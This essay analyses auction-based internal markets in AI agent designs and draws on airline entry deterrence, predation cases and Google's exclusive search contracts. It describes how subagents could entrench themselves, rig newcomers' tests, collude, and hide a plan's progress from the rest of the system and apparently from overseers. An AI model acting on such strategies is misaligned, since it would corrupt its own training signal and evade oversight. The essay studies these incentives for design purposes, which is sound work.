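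But a promise gives no protection if conditions get worse because the newcomer is in control. One of the paper's proofs uses tests of this sort for a different purpose, to show that two boundedly rational inductive agents playing each other can settle on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though both aim only at the current round's reward. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 1. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 would keep its promise in an ordinary round. In the proof, each agent tests such hypotheses only in rounds when the other agent also defects. The hypothesis then receives 0.2 on every test, 0.7 less than it promised, so the agent can validly reject it for ever.

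In that game the rigged tests support cooperation. In an internal market, an incumbent that could spoil the working conditions whenever a newcomer won would also meet the coverage criterion. The newcomer would get its turns, fail them, and build up a long record of broken promises.

Allowances also stop mattering once new subagents can no longer enter the market. *Economy of Minds* freezes the population and its bids at the end of training, and after that makes no payments and creates no new subagents. Subagents in such a system would have an incentive to hold a strong position when training ends, since no rival could displace them afterwards.

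### Why the theory says nothing about plans

Oesterheld and colleagues define the agent's task as choosing whatever yields the highest reward in the present decision, regardless of its effect on later ones. The agent is therefore myopic because of how its task is defined, not because its hypotheses compete. It will choose an option that yields 0.6 today and halves all of tomorrow's rewards over one that yields 0.5 and does no damage, because the hypothesis recommending the first option correctly predicts a reward of 0.6.

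Unlike the Hayek machine, this market has no resale, so the whole system is short-sighted. A hypothesis can still attempt a longer plan by accepting losses at first, but then Demski's free-rider argument fully applies.

Suppose a plan takes three rounds and earns 0.9 at the end, while other hypotheses can earn 0.2 in any round. The planner has to bid just over 0.2 in each of the first two rounds and earns nothing in either. In the third round, any rival that can finish the plan can bid up to 0.9, which leaves the planner about 0.4 down whether it wins or loses. If no rival can finish the plan, the planner wins the third round for just over 0.2 and makes about 0.3 overall. It can therefore gain from a long plan only by withholding the last step from its rivals.

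Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Sam Eisenstat, who study mathematical theories of agents, considered how to extend the auction to such plans. One solution is to let a hypothesis, or a group of them, buy a whole sequence of actions and the reward that follows for a single sum. The planner could then bid just over 0.6 for all three rounds and collect the 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that combinatorial auctions, which accept bids on bundles of items, could make the agent optimise across decisions.

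While one subagent holds a multi-step contract, another may offer more for the remaining steps. The auction rules must specify whether the holder has to accept, an issue that doesn't arise in one-step auctions.

### If the holder may refuse

A subagent that holds control and can refuse every offer for it can finish its plan. But Gietelink Oldenziel and Eisenstat point out that a subagent that starts out rich could buy very long periods of control for less than they are worth, then use the steady income to keep the others from buying any.

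Suppose an incumbent earns 1 a day from control and has savings of 60. A newcomer would earn 2 a day, but has only 5. If the market sells control one day at a time, the newcomer can bid almost 2 every day. To keep control, the incumbent has to pay about 2 a day, so it loses about 1 a day and can hold out for about two months. If the market instead sells control for 100 days at a time, the contract is worth 200 to the newcomer, which can still offer only 5. The incumbent pays slightly more than 5, earns 100 and finishes with about 155. If the newcomer has meanwhile saved another 10 from its allowance, the incumbent pays about 15 for the next contract and finishes with about 240.

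The incumbent has the same skills and savings in both cases. Long contracts help it because a small difference in daily value adds up to a large sum that only a rich bidder can pay in advance. Long exclusive contracts can protect established firms in a similar way.

The proof that no hypothesis is shut out forever holds only if contracts have a maximum length. If each round yields at most 1 and no contract runs for more than k rounds, a waiting hypothesis needs a balance of k instead of 1, and its allowances will eventually provide that. Without a maximum length, no balance is certain to be enough, and a contract that never expired would end the auctions.

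Subagents could also achieve something like a long contract by working together. *Economy of Minds* notes that payments within a group cancel out, so bankruptcy reliably removes a cartel only if every subgroup that might survive loses money to the outside world. Suppose two subagents take turns buying control from each other for 50 when it is worth 10. The pair loses nothing on these trades, because one receives what the other pays. An outsider would have to pay more than 50 to break in, and would then depend on the pair to buy control back at the inflated price.

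### If the holder must sell

The alternative is a forced sale, in which the holder must give up its contract to anyone who offers more than it paid. This stops incumbents from keeping a long contract they bought cheaply. But Gietelink Oldenziel and Eisenstat found that the rule can destroy good plans through what they call the hyena problem.

In their example, the agent chooses an action on day 1, a fair coin lands on day 2, and the reward arrives on day 3. The reward is 15 for heads and 5 for tails, so the plan is worth 10 on average, more than any alternative. A sensible planner would pay up to 10 for the contract. But on day 2, a "hyena" can look at the coin. If it landed heads, the hyena buys the contract for slightly more than the planner paid. If it landed tails, the hyena leaves the planner with the 5.

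Their example does not work out how far the planner's bid would fall, but the calculation is short. Suppose the planner pays b and there is only one raider, which offers barely more than b after heads. The planner gets back b half the time and 5 the other half:

value to the planner = b/2 + 2.5

If the planner pays 10, the contract is worth only 7.5 to it. If it cuts its bid to 7.5, the raider can also buy for less, and the contract's value drops to 6.25. The bid keeps falling until it reaches 5, the only price at which the planner breaks even. An alternative action with a guaranteed payoff of 6 would now win the auction, and the system would lose 4 on average by taking it.

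Even if heads came up 99% of the time, making the plan worth 14.9, a lone raider would still drive the planner's bid down to 5. The planner can never gain from a good outcome, so any bid above the worst outcome's value loses money on average.

Competition among raiders can restore the contract's value. If two raiders see the coin and bid against each other after heads, they push the price up to 15. The planner then receives 15 half the time and 5 the other half, so its contract is worth 10 again. If competition is weaker and the bidding stops at 12, the contract is worth 8.5. As with the second-price auctions, the result depends on whether a second bidder knows nearly as much as the first.

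Forced sales at the purchase price discourage risky plans, and they discourage long ones only because more news tends to arrive during a long plan. A lone hyena, which is a kind of free rider, is therefore an unreliable tool for a designer who wants competition to discourage long plans. A harmful plan that was certain to pay 10 would be safe from hyenas, because nobody would offer more than 10 for it.

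The rule also rewards secrecy. Suppose the planner has to pay 8 for the contract because an alternative is worth 8. If a lone raider can see the coin, the planner expects to get back 6.5, a loss of 1.5. If the planner can hide the coin, the raider has to value the contract at 10 and will buy it at just over 8 without waiting for news, so the planner breaks even. The planner would therefore pay up to 1.5 to hide its plan's progress from the rest of the system, and presumably also from its overseers.

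Gietelink Oldenziel and Eisenstat suggest letting the planner's bids depend on the coin. It could bid 15 for the contract after heads and 5 after tails, which would leave the hyena nothing to take. But the planner would then have to track every event that might change the contract's value, instead of just the average. A separate prediction market could supply the forecasts, but its traders would need a reason to forecast things that matter for decisions. If the two markets were too closely connected, forecasts about actions the system never took would again go untested, as in the example of the intensive care unit.

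Letting the holder bid for its own contract would protect it from hyenas, if it knows how the coin landed. But a holder that outbids everyone pays itself, so a rich incumbent could use the same right to refuse all offers. A bid of 15 after heads would protect an investment, while a bid of 30 could only be meant to keep others out. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the contract was worth. The market could instead require the holder to name a selling price and pay a regular charge on it, so that an inflated price costs money.

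### Control for a fixed number of steps

AI researcher Richard Ngo has outlined a model of an agent in which internal traders bid to control its actions for the next N steps. He argues for selling several steps together because a trader that wants to carry out a complicated plan needs control of every part, while one that only expects the plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it.

The contract length, N, sets how long a plan is safe from interruption and how long a better newcomer has to wait. Suppose the holder cannot be forced to sell, and a newcomer that would earn 1 more per step arrives at a random time. If N is 10, the newcomer waits about 5 steps and the system loses about 5. If N is 100, the loss is about 50. A subagent under such a contract has a reason to plan up to N steps ahead but no further, unless it expects to win the next auction too. In that case, it may spend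 the last steps of its contract hindering other bidders.

Ngo's traders can also earn money by predicting what the agent will observe, and can spend it on votes about which outcomes the agent should reward. A rich trader could therefore entrench itself in another way, by voting to reward something it finds easy and using the proceeds to buy more votes. When a reader raised this problem, Ngo replied that other traders would notice the easy reward and bid up the price of control. To keep making a profit, the rich trader would have to choose an outcome that only it could produce, which Ngo thought would be much harder.

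He also suggested making each extra vote cost more than the last. Under quadratic voting, for instance, the cost is the square of the number of votes, so a trader that spends 100 times as much gets only 10 times the votes. The reader was not fully convinced, arguing that a trader that already held most of the money could stay in charge by continuing to invest in a task that others could do just as well. The reader saw no real solution except giving other traders random chances or random gifts of money, which is close to what the allowances do in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction.

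Computation costs money in Ngo's model, so traders that do similar calculations can save by merging. Merging could also weaken competition, because a trader that merges with its closest rival no longer has to match that rival's bids. The two strongest bidders might therefore gain from merging even if it saved no computation.

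## How airlines responded to the threat of entry

An incumbent can remove a rival that is already bidding by merging with it, or deter a rival from bidding by changing what that rival expects to earn. Some of economists' best evidence on deterrence comes from passenger airlines, because each route between two airports is a separate small market and the US government collects a large sample of fares.

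Until 1978 the government also decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress then opened the routes to nearly any airline, partly because it hoped the possibility of competition would hold fares down on routes that only one airline flew.

### Routes that anyone could enter

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig turned this hope into a formal theory. Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982) defined a contestable market as one that firms can enter on equal terms and leave without cost. Suppose a lone airline charges $120 for a seat that costs $100 to provide. A rival can fly the route at $115, make $15 a seat, and move its planes elsewhere when the fare falls. To keep rivals out, the lone airline has to charge $100, so even a monopolist earns no economic rent.

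Hit-and-run entry works only if the rival can collect its profit before the incumbent responds. Baumol accepted that real markets rarely, if ever, fully meet his conditions, and offered the theory as a benchmark. He also warned that replacing incumbents easily can be wasteful. When long-lived equipment is cheaper to build on a large scale, rivals may displace the lowest-cost producer, just as a hyena can ruin a good plan by buying out the planner.

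An auction that sells control one step at a time comes close to Baumol's ideal, because a newcomer can buy control, use it once and sell it. The auction is further from that ideal if the newcomer needs several turns to learn the job and cannot recover what it loses while learning.

Bailey and Panzar (1981), in *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation*, counted 1,686 nonstop domestic routes at the start of 1980, of which 1,161 had a single carrier. They argued that the threat of entry could still restrain fares on such routes, because an airline could recover most of its investment in a route by flying the planes elsewhere. In the year to July 1979, airlines had added 449 nonstop services and dropped 332. Bailey and Panzar thought that the threat of entry by large airlines was already restraining fares on the longer routes of small regional carriers. But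 on the large airlines' own routes, fares changed when competitors arrived, which should not happen if the threat alone is enough to restrain fares.

Later studies found evidence against the theory. Graham, Kaplan and Sibley (1983) found that fares in late 1980 and early 1981 still depended on how concentrated a route was. Hurdle, Johnson and colleagues (1989), in *Concentration, Potential Entry, and Performance in the Airline Industry*, rejected perfect contestability using data from 867 routes in 1985. But comparisons between routes can mislead, because a route that is unusually cheap to serve may have both low fares and many airlines even if the number of airlines didn't lower the fares.

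Whinston and Collins (1990), in *Entry, Contestability, and Deregulated Airline Markets*, avoided this problem by looking at share prices. In a contestable market an incumbent has no economic profit to lose, so news of a rival should not change its value. They studied 24 announcements of new routes by People Express, a low-fare airline, in 1984 and 1985. The average incumbent on such a route lost $3 million to $6 million in value, equivalent to flying empty planes on the route for three to five months. Incumbents' fares then fell by about 35%.

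Whinston and Collins argued that People Express's lower costs could not by themselves explain the losses. They reasoned that an incumbent could lose value only if it had been earning a profit on the route or had money tied up there that it could not recover, and either would violate the theory.

### Why a price war is a doubtful threat

An incumbent with a profit to protect could threaten to cut its fares below cost whenever a rival appeared. Economists call this predation, and many have doubted that it makes sense. In *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), John McGee examined the trial record of the case that broke up Standard Oil, the textbook example of a predator, and found little evidence that the company had used the tactic.

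McGee argued that a price war hurts the larger firm more. If the incumbent sells 90 seats a day and the entrant 10, a fare $10 below cost loses the incumbent $900 a day and the entrant $100. Buying the rival would usually be cheaper. Even if the entrant gives up, the high fares that follow will attract another.

Reinhard Selten found a deeper difficulty, which he called the chain-store paradox (1978). His example was a shop with branches in 20 towns, but it works equally well for an airline with 20 routes that faces a different possible entrant on each, one after another. The payoffs on each route are:

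| | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 5 | 0 |
| Entrant comes in and the incumbent shares the route | 2 | 1 |
| Entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | 0 | −1 |

If everyone reasons ahead, the incumbent shares every route, even though giving up 2 on one route by fighting early could frighten entrants away from many others. On the last route, there is nobody left to frighten, so the incumbent will share, and the entrant knows this and comes in. On the nineteenth route, everyone can foresee that the incumbent will share the twentieth whatever happens now, so fighting gains nothing there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier route, back to the first. All 20 entrants come in, and the incumbent earns 40 in total when it could have earned 100.

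Selten called this a paradox because he didn't believe a sensible owner would behave that way. The reasoning holds only if there is a last route that everyone knows about and entrants are certain of the incumbent's payoffs. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), showed what happens if entrants think there is a small chance that the incumbent is "tough", meaning that it prefers to fight.

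On the last route, an entrant stays out if it puts the chance that the incumbent is tough above one half. On the route before, an ordinary incumbent may fight to make the last entrant think it is tough. If it always bluffed this way, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight. In equilibrium, it bluffs just often enough for a fight to raise the suspicion of toughness to one half. The overall chance of a fight is then twice the initial suspicion, so the second-to-last entrant stays out if that suspicion is above one quarter.

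Each additional route halves the suspicion needed to deter entry. With seven routes left, it is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. Entrants who see a 1% chance that the incumbent is tough will therefore stay out of the first 14 routes without the incumbent having to fight, and deterrence breaks down only towards the end.

A subagent would need to face a series of rivals to build such a reputation, and those rivals would have to be able to see how it had treated earlier ones and choose not to bid. Many designs lack such rivals. In *Economy of Minds*, for example, the system creates newcomers and sets their bids by rule, so they cannot be deterred.

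### Capacity, signals and finance

An incumbent can make a threat believable by spending money in advance, as Avinash Dixit explained in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). Suppose an incumbent earns 10 alone on a route and 4 if it shares. Flooding the route with seats would ruin the entrant and bring the incumbent 5, but the extra plane would cost 3. The incumbent would rather share and earn 4 than fight and earn 2, so the entrant comes in.

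Now suppose the incumbent pays the 3 for the plane beforehand and cannot get it back. Because that money is spent either way, the incumbent would end up with 1 if it shared the route with the entrant and 2 if it flooded it. The entrant can work out that the incumbent would flood the route, so it stays away, and the incumbent keeps the route to itself for a profit of 7.

Planes are a poor way to commit to defending a route, because an airline that can move a plane onto the route can also move it off. This mobility is why routes were thought to be contestable. A subagent could commit itself through an expense that it could not undo and that would make it cheaper to outbid a newcomer later, such as prepaid computing time that it could not resell.

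A low fare can also deter entry by signaling that the incumbent is efficient. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed this modern theory of limit pricing in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (1982). Suppose an efficient incumbent would normally charge $80 and an inefficient one $100, and an entrant can make money only against the inefficient one. Keeping the entrant out is worth 5 to either incumbent. If charging $80 costs the inefficient airline only 3, it will imitate the efficient one, and the entrant can't tell from an $80 fare which type it faces.

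A fare of $70 may be evidence that the incumbent airline is efficient. If charging it costs an inefficient airline 6 and an efficient one only 1, only the efficient airline will do so. The cut from $80 to $70 then deters entry on exactly those routes where entrants would have lost money anyway, and passengers pay less than they would have without the threat of entry. Limit pricing protects an inefficient incumbent only when entrants would stay out without learning which kind of airline they face. Both kinds can then charge $80, and entrants can't tell them apart by their fares.

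A high bid from a subagent is like a low fare from an airline, since both give up profit now. But the bid would work as a signal only if rivals were unsure how good the subagent was and used its bids to judge whether to compete.

Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein gave another reason to start a price war in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990). Lenders often cannot tell whether a young firm did badly because of bad luck or because its managers kept the money. One solution is to lend again only after a good year, but this gives an incumbent with large reserves a reason to cut prices so that the young firm has a bad year and loses its funding.

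Suppose an entrant has an 80% chance of a good year if left alone and a 40% chance in a price war. If the entrant's departure is worth 10 to the incumbent, the war brings an expected gain of 4, so it is worthwhile if it costs 3. The lender could remove this incentive by promising to renew the loan whatever the entrant's results, but then the entrant's managers could keep the money and report a loss.

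Baum and Durdanovic's machine already treats newcomers much as these lenders do, removing any whose wealth falls below its starting balance, so a subagent there would need only a way to spoil a newcomer's first few turns. This seems the easiest of these strategies to copy, because it works by making the newcomer lose wealth, whether or not the newcomer can understand a threat or draw conclusions from a bid.

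### Fare cuts before Southwest arrived

These theories are difficult to test because a successful threat keeps the entrant out, so there is no entry to observe. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, got around this problem by following the expansion of Southwest Airlines, a large low-fare carrier. For instance, when Southwest started flying from Washington Dulles in 2006, it already served Cleveland but did not immediately fly between the two. Airlines on that route could see that it might do so soon.

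In data from 1993 to 2004, Southwest had an 18.5% chance of entering a route in any quarter once it was operating at both ends, compared with about 0.25% when it operated at only one end. Goolsbee and Syverson identified 704 routes that came under threat when Southwest opened at the second airport. They tracked seven major airlines' fares on these routes, comparing them with the same airlines' fares two to three years before the threat began.

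| Stage | Fares compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Southwest opens at the second airport | 17% lower |
| Three or more quarters later, still no entry | 24% lower |
| Southwest starts flying the route | 21% lower |
| Three or more quarters after entry | 29% lower |

More than half of Southwest's eventual effect on fares therefore came before it began flying the route. The cuts seem to have begun about nine months before it started service at the second airport, around the time incumbents would have heard of its plans. The 24% figure is harder to interpret, because Southwest may have waited longer on routes where fares had fallen most.

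Falling costs at the airports do not explain the fare cuts. When Goolsbee and Syverson controlled for the same airlines' fares on other routes from those airports, the estimated cut fell only from 17% to 15%. The cuts were also narrowly targeted. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago Midway, for example, fares on the corresponding route from nearby O'Hare did not fall.

Incumbents do not seem to have added capacity to deter Southwest. Goolsbee and Syverson found no statistically significant increase in seats or flights, while the share of seats filled rose. They could not rule out a small increase in capacity, but if there was none, that would fit the argument that planes are too easy to move for extra capacity to be a convincing commitment.

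The purpose of the fare cuts is less clear. Southwest announced that it would fly another 223 routes as soon as it opened at the second airport, so incumbents had almost no chance of keeping it out. Fares on those routes did not fall significantly before it arrived. This suggests that the cuts elsewhere were meant to deter entry, but the difference between the two groups of routes was not statistically significant either. Incumbents might instead have been building customer loyalty because they expected Southwest to enter. In an earlier draft, Goolsbee and Syverson found larger cuts on routes with more business travellers, who use frequent-flyer programmes most.

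If incumbents hoped to keep Southwest out, they usually failed. Southwest had entered 533 of the 704 threatened routes by the end of 2004, though the fare cuts may have delayed its entry or kept it off some of the others.

Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge (2020), in *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing with an Application to the Airline Industry*, argued that signalling can explain cuts this large. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the incumbent signals once, before a single decision about entry. In Sweeting and colleagues' model, the incumbent has to keep signalling, which helps to produce much bigger price changes. Part of the reason may be that an established entrant can take profits for years. If keeping it out is worth 15 instead of 5, an inefficient airline will give up more profit to look efficient, and an efficient one must cut fares further to distinguish itself. Their calibrated model predicted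 a pattern of price changes across routes similar to the real one. This makes signalling a plausible explanation for the fare cuts, but it doesn't rule out the loyalty explanation.

### American Airlines at Dallas

In May 1999 the US government sued American Airlines for fighting off small competitors at its main hub, Dallas/Fort Worth. A hub is an airport where passengers from many of an airline's routes change planes. American carried about 70% of the passengers boarding at Dallas/Fort Worth, and Delta, the next largest airline there, carried about 18%. Between 1995 and 1997 three low-fare airlines, Vanguard, Sun Jet and Western Pacific, began or expanded services from Dallas.

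American matched their fares, sold more seats at the lower prices and added flights or larger planes, overriding its own planning models, which had indicated that the extra capacity would lose money. Each rival withdrew or failed to establish itself. The Tenth Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. AMR Corporation* (2003), the appeal ruling in the case, gives the figures for the route to Wichita, which Vanguard left in December 1996:

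| Period | American's average fare | Seats per month |
|---|---|---|
| June 1994 to May 1995 | $99–108 | 21,314–32,109 |
| October to December 1996 | $58–61 | 44,798–47,588 |
| July 1997 to June 1998 | $88–102 | 29,939–33,790 |
| July 1998 to June 1999 | $100–123 | 25,891–33,790 |

American added the seats in response to its rivals and removed many of them after the rivals had gone, which was different from Dixit's kind of commitment.

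The Justice Department's complaint in *United States of America v. AMR Corporation* (1999) described a deliberate strategy and quoted American's chief executive as saying in 1996 that if the airline was not going to get the newcomers out, there was "no point to diminish profit". This reasoning is very close to the definition of deterrence. The department also alleged that American planned to investigate the newcomers' finances, work out how full their planes had to be to break even, and count their passengers at the gate. Against Southwest, which had plenty of money and a base at the other Dallas airport, American allegedly set fares and capacity on the assumption that Southwest would stay. If these allegations are right, American chose its targets much as Bolton and Scharfstein's theory would predict.

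They would also explain why Dallas was not contestable. A newcomer that left could move its planes elsewhere, but it could not recover what it had spent on gates, ticket counters and advertising. The Justice Department added that a hub airline could change fares and seats "virtually overnight", which would leave a newcomer no time to make a profit before the hub airline responded.

### Why the government lost

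The government never got a full trial. The law it relied on came from *Brooke Group* (1993), a Supreme Court case about cigarette prices, which requires proof that the accused firm priced below an appropriate measure of cost and had a dangerous probability of recouping its losses through higher prices later. The trial judge found that the government had failed on both points and, as FlightGlobal reported, described American's conduct as "bare, not brass-knuckle, competition". The Tenth Circuit upheld the decision in July 2003 on the pricing point alone.

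Courts usually compare prices with average variable cost, which covers expenses such as fuel that change with output. Airlines rarely fail this test because, as the law firm WilmerHale (2003) noted, their variable costs are low enough that they can cut fares drastically and still pass. Nobody disputed that American's fares on each route as a whole had stayed above average variable cost. The government argued that the added flights cost more than they brought in, and offered four calculations to show this.

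The Tenth Circuit accepted that other measures of cost could be valid but rejected all four calculations. Two included overheads that American would have paid anyway. Another came closer to measuring the cost of the extra flights but still included expenses for ticket agents, ramp workers and security that American's accounts divided among flights by formula.

The remaining calculation measured whether a route's total profit fell after American added flights. The court explained its objection with an example. An airline has $20.6 million in revenue on a route that costs $18 million to operate. It adds a flight that costs $0.5 million and brings in $1 million, but its other flights lose $0.6 million in sales. The route's profit falls from $2.6 million to $2.5 million. The court considered the added flight profitable all the same, and thought that punishing it would discourage airlines from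 expanding.

The example also shows how hard deterrence is to prove. The flight increased the airline's total sales by only $0.4 million, which was $0.1 million less than it cost. The airline might have paid that $0.1 million to drive out a rival, or it might have lost those sales to the rival anyway. A designer checking a subagent's accounts would have the same difficulty, unless they could rerun the task without the rival and see whether the subagent still spent the money.

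### Who pays for a price war

The recoupment test expresses McGee's doubts as a calculation. If a price war costs 10 and has an even chance of success, the profits afterwards must be worth more than 20, and they must arrive before the next entrant does. The Supreme Court concluded from such reasoning that predation is rarely tried and even more rarely works. The Tenth Circuit was less sceptical, noting newer economic theories in which a firm fights in one market and recovers the cost in others. The government made this argument about Dallas, claiming that American would lose money on four routes and earn it back on the rest through its reputation for fighting entrants.

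The evidence on whether that reputation worked is mixed. Five more low-fare airlines entered Dallas between 1997 and 2000, and the number of low-fare passengers there rose by over 30% in the year to May 2000. The lawsuit may have encouraged them, since American had reason to be careful while it was in court. But low-fare airlines still had only 2.4% of Dallas passengers, compared with 16.8% in Atlanta.

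Demski's free-rider argument also applies to recouping the cost of predation, because every competitor that remains after an entrant is driven out benefits from the higher prices. Suppose a price war costs 3 and the higher fares afterwards are worth 8 to the remaining airlines together. If each airline's share of the gain matched its share of passengers, American would receive 5.6 and Delta only 1.4. American would profit even if it fought the price war in Dallas by itself, and Delta would do better to let it. The accused firm in *Brooke Group* had only about 12% of the cigarette market, so most of the benefit of any price war would have gone to its competitors. Free riding can therefore protect newcomers when several incumbents are of similar size, but it gives them little protection from a dominant one.

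A subagent that cared only about its next sale would not start a price war, because the losses come first. Selection could still produce subagents that behave like predatory firms, much as it spread cooperation among the myopic learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A subagent that happened to overbid whenever a newcomer appeared might lose a little each time but outlast its rivals and grow rich without looking ahead.

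## Exclusive contracts and the purchase of rivals

While an airline cuts fares to drive out an entrant, passengers get cheap seats. An incumbent can also keep a newcomer out without lowering prices, by buying the newcomer or by paying the newcomer's likely customers to stay away. The largest recent example of such payments is the $26.3 billion Google spent in 2021 to be the default search engine on browsers and phones.

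### Google's payments for default placement

Most people search from the bar at the top of a browser or the search box on a phone's home screen, rather than by typing a search engine's address. The bar and the box both send queries to a default engine. Users can change the default but rarely do, and many don't know there is one.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes the contracts behind these defaults. It presents the government's side, but draws on a court's findings after a ten-week trial. Google's first licence with Apple let Apple preload other search engines. In 2005, when Google began to worry that Yahoo might replace it, it offered Apple a share of its advertising revenue in return for being the only default in Apple's browser, Safari. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to pick another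 default and still receive revenue. Google refused, and by 2022 it was paying Apple $20 billion a year.

Android phone makers signed two kinds of contract with Google. One let them install Google's app store for free if they also put its search box on the home screen and preloaded its Chrome browser. The other gave phone makers and mobile carriers a share of advertising revenue if they preloaded no rival search engine. They were allowed to refuse the money, but the court found the sums too large to turn down.

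In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google handled nearly 90% of US queries, and Microsoft's Bing, the next largest engine, handled 6%. About half of all US queries went through search defaults covered by Google's exclusive contracts.

The judge's main concern was data. Search engines use clicks to improve their rankings, so an engine with few users improves slowly and attracts few more. Google had trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries without outside help. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it could not get efficient distribution.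 Venture capitalists came to regard search as a "no fly zone" for investment.

Google also has a good product, and the judge did not treat the contracts as the sole cause of its dominance. An experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), suggests why the effects of quality and contracts are hard to separate. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, seemingly because most users thought Google was better. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted preferred to keep it, so many people had apparently rejected Bing without knowing how good it was.

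### Why a buyer might refuse to sign

Before 1978, US courts came close to banning exclusive-dealing contracts, in which one party agrees to trade only with the other. Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley credit Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox*, published that year, with changing the law. Bork and Richard Posner belonged to the Chicago school of antitrust, which doubted that a buyer would ever sign a contract that harmed it.

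Suppose a monopoly price would bring the incumbent 8 from a customer and cost that customer 10. The customer loses more than the incumbent gains because it also gives up purchases it would have made at a lower price. The incumbent will pay at most 8 for exclusivity, but the customer will accept no less than 10. If the customer signs anyway, the contract must have some other benefit, such as giving the incumbent a reason to train the customer's staff.

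Google made a related argument on appeal. It wrote that Apple and Firefox developer Mozilla "sensibly chose" Google because it served their users best and earned them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

The Chicago argument works only if the party that signs the contract also bears the harm. *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive* (Gratz and Reisinger, 2011) points out that the argument assumes buyers are final consumers or firms that do not compete with one another. Apple signed Google's contract, but advertisers paid for the lack of competition. The judge found that the agreements let Google raise the price of text advertisements, often by 5% to 15% at a time. If exclusivity earns Google 8 and costs advertisers 10, Google can pay Apple 3 and keep 5, because the advertisers have no say in the deal.

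Economists have also shown how an incumbent can persuade buyers to sign exclusive contracts even though they would gain from competition. In one theory the entrant pays for the exclusion, and in another the buyers fail to coordinate.

### Making the entrant pay

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) gives an example with one buyer, who values a product at 1. The incumbent can make it for 1/2. An entrant may appear later, with a cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

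Without a contract, the entrant comes in whenever its cost is below the incumbent's cost of 1/2, which happens with probability 1/2. It then wins the sale by charging just under 1/2. If it stays out, the incumbent charges 1. The buyer therefore gains 1/2 if the entrant comes in and nothing otherwise, an average of 1/4.

Now suppose the incumbent offers to sell at 3/4, and the buyer agrees to pay damages of 1/2 if it buys elsewhere. The buyer will switch only if the entrant charges 1/4 or less, since 1/4 plus the damages equals the incumbent's price. The entrant can profit at that price only if its cost is below 1/4, so the chance of entry falls to 1/4.

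| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entry | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Buyer's average gain | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Incumbent's average profit | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Entrant's average profit | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
| Total | 0.625 | 0.59375 |

The buyer loses nothing by signing, and a slightly lower price would make it better off. The incumbent gains because it either sells at 3/4 or collects damages of 1/2. This gain comes from the entrant, which has to cut its price from 1/2 to 1/4 to win the customer. Total surplus falls because the contract keeps out entrants with costs between 1/4 and 1/2, who could make the product more cheaply than the incumbent.

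The theory applies only if the entrant would earn some profit for the incumbent to take. If two equally efficient entrants arrived together, competition would push the price down to their cost, and damages could not push it any lower. Fixed costs of entry also weaken the scheme, because an entrant that expects too little profit will stay out and the incumbent will collect no damages.

The parties may also change the contract once the entrant arrives. An entrant with a cost of 0.4 cannot offer a price of 1/4, but the incumbent could cut the damages to 0.28. If the entrant then charged 0.45, the buyer would pay 0.73 in all instead of 0.75, the incumbent would receive 0.28 instead of its usual profit of 0.25, and the entrant would make 0.05. All three would gain, so the contract would no longer keep an efficient entrant out.

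Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, confirmed that Aghion and Bolton's result fails if the contract can be renegotiated, but found that it holds again if the incumbent can also invest in lowering its costs. High damages then encourage the incumbent to invest too much, which forces the entrant to accept a lower price.

Damages for breaking an exclusive contract need not harm final consumers. Gratz and Reisinger studied buyers that compete to resell the product. An efficient entrant can persuade these buyers to break their contracts only by charging a wholesale price low enough to offset the damages. The buyers then pass some of that reduction on to consumers.

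In the government's account, Google's contracts have no breach penalty of this kind. But a phone maker that switched would lose its share of Google's revenue, and a rival would have to compensate it for that loss. The effect on the rival is similar to that of a penalty, although Google has to pay the phone maker while the arrangement lasts.

### Buyers who cannot coordinate

The second theory does not require a payment from the entrant. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a market with 100 customers where a new seller needs at least 15 of them to cover its costs. If the incumbent signs 86 customers to exclusive contracts, only 14 are left, so no one enters. A customer that expects the others to sign expects no entrant, so it loses nothing by signing too. All the customers would get lower prices if they all refused, but no customer can bring that about alone.

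This version relies on pessimism, since customers who expected the others to refuse would refuse too. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000) showed that an incumbent can exclude an entrant without that pessimism by offering some customers better terms than others. Suppose again that monopoly brings the incumbent 8 per customer and costs each customer 10, but that an entrant needs 50 of the 100 customers. The incumbent can pay 51 customers 10 each, or 510 in total, and then earn 800 by charging all 100 the monopoly price. The 49 customers without contracts help fund the exclusion by paying that price, but receive nothing in return.

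The incumbent can do better still by approaching customers one at a time. The first customer knows that if it refuses, the incumbent can still profitably sign 51 of the remaining 99. Its refusal would not bring in an entrant, so it will sign for almost nothing. Each later customer is in the same position because enough others always remain, so the incumbent can exclude the entrant at almost no cost.

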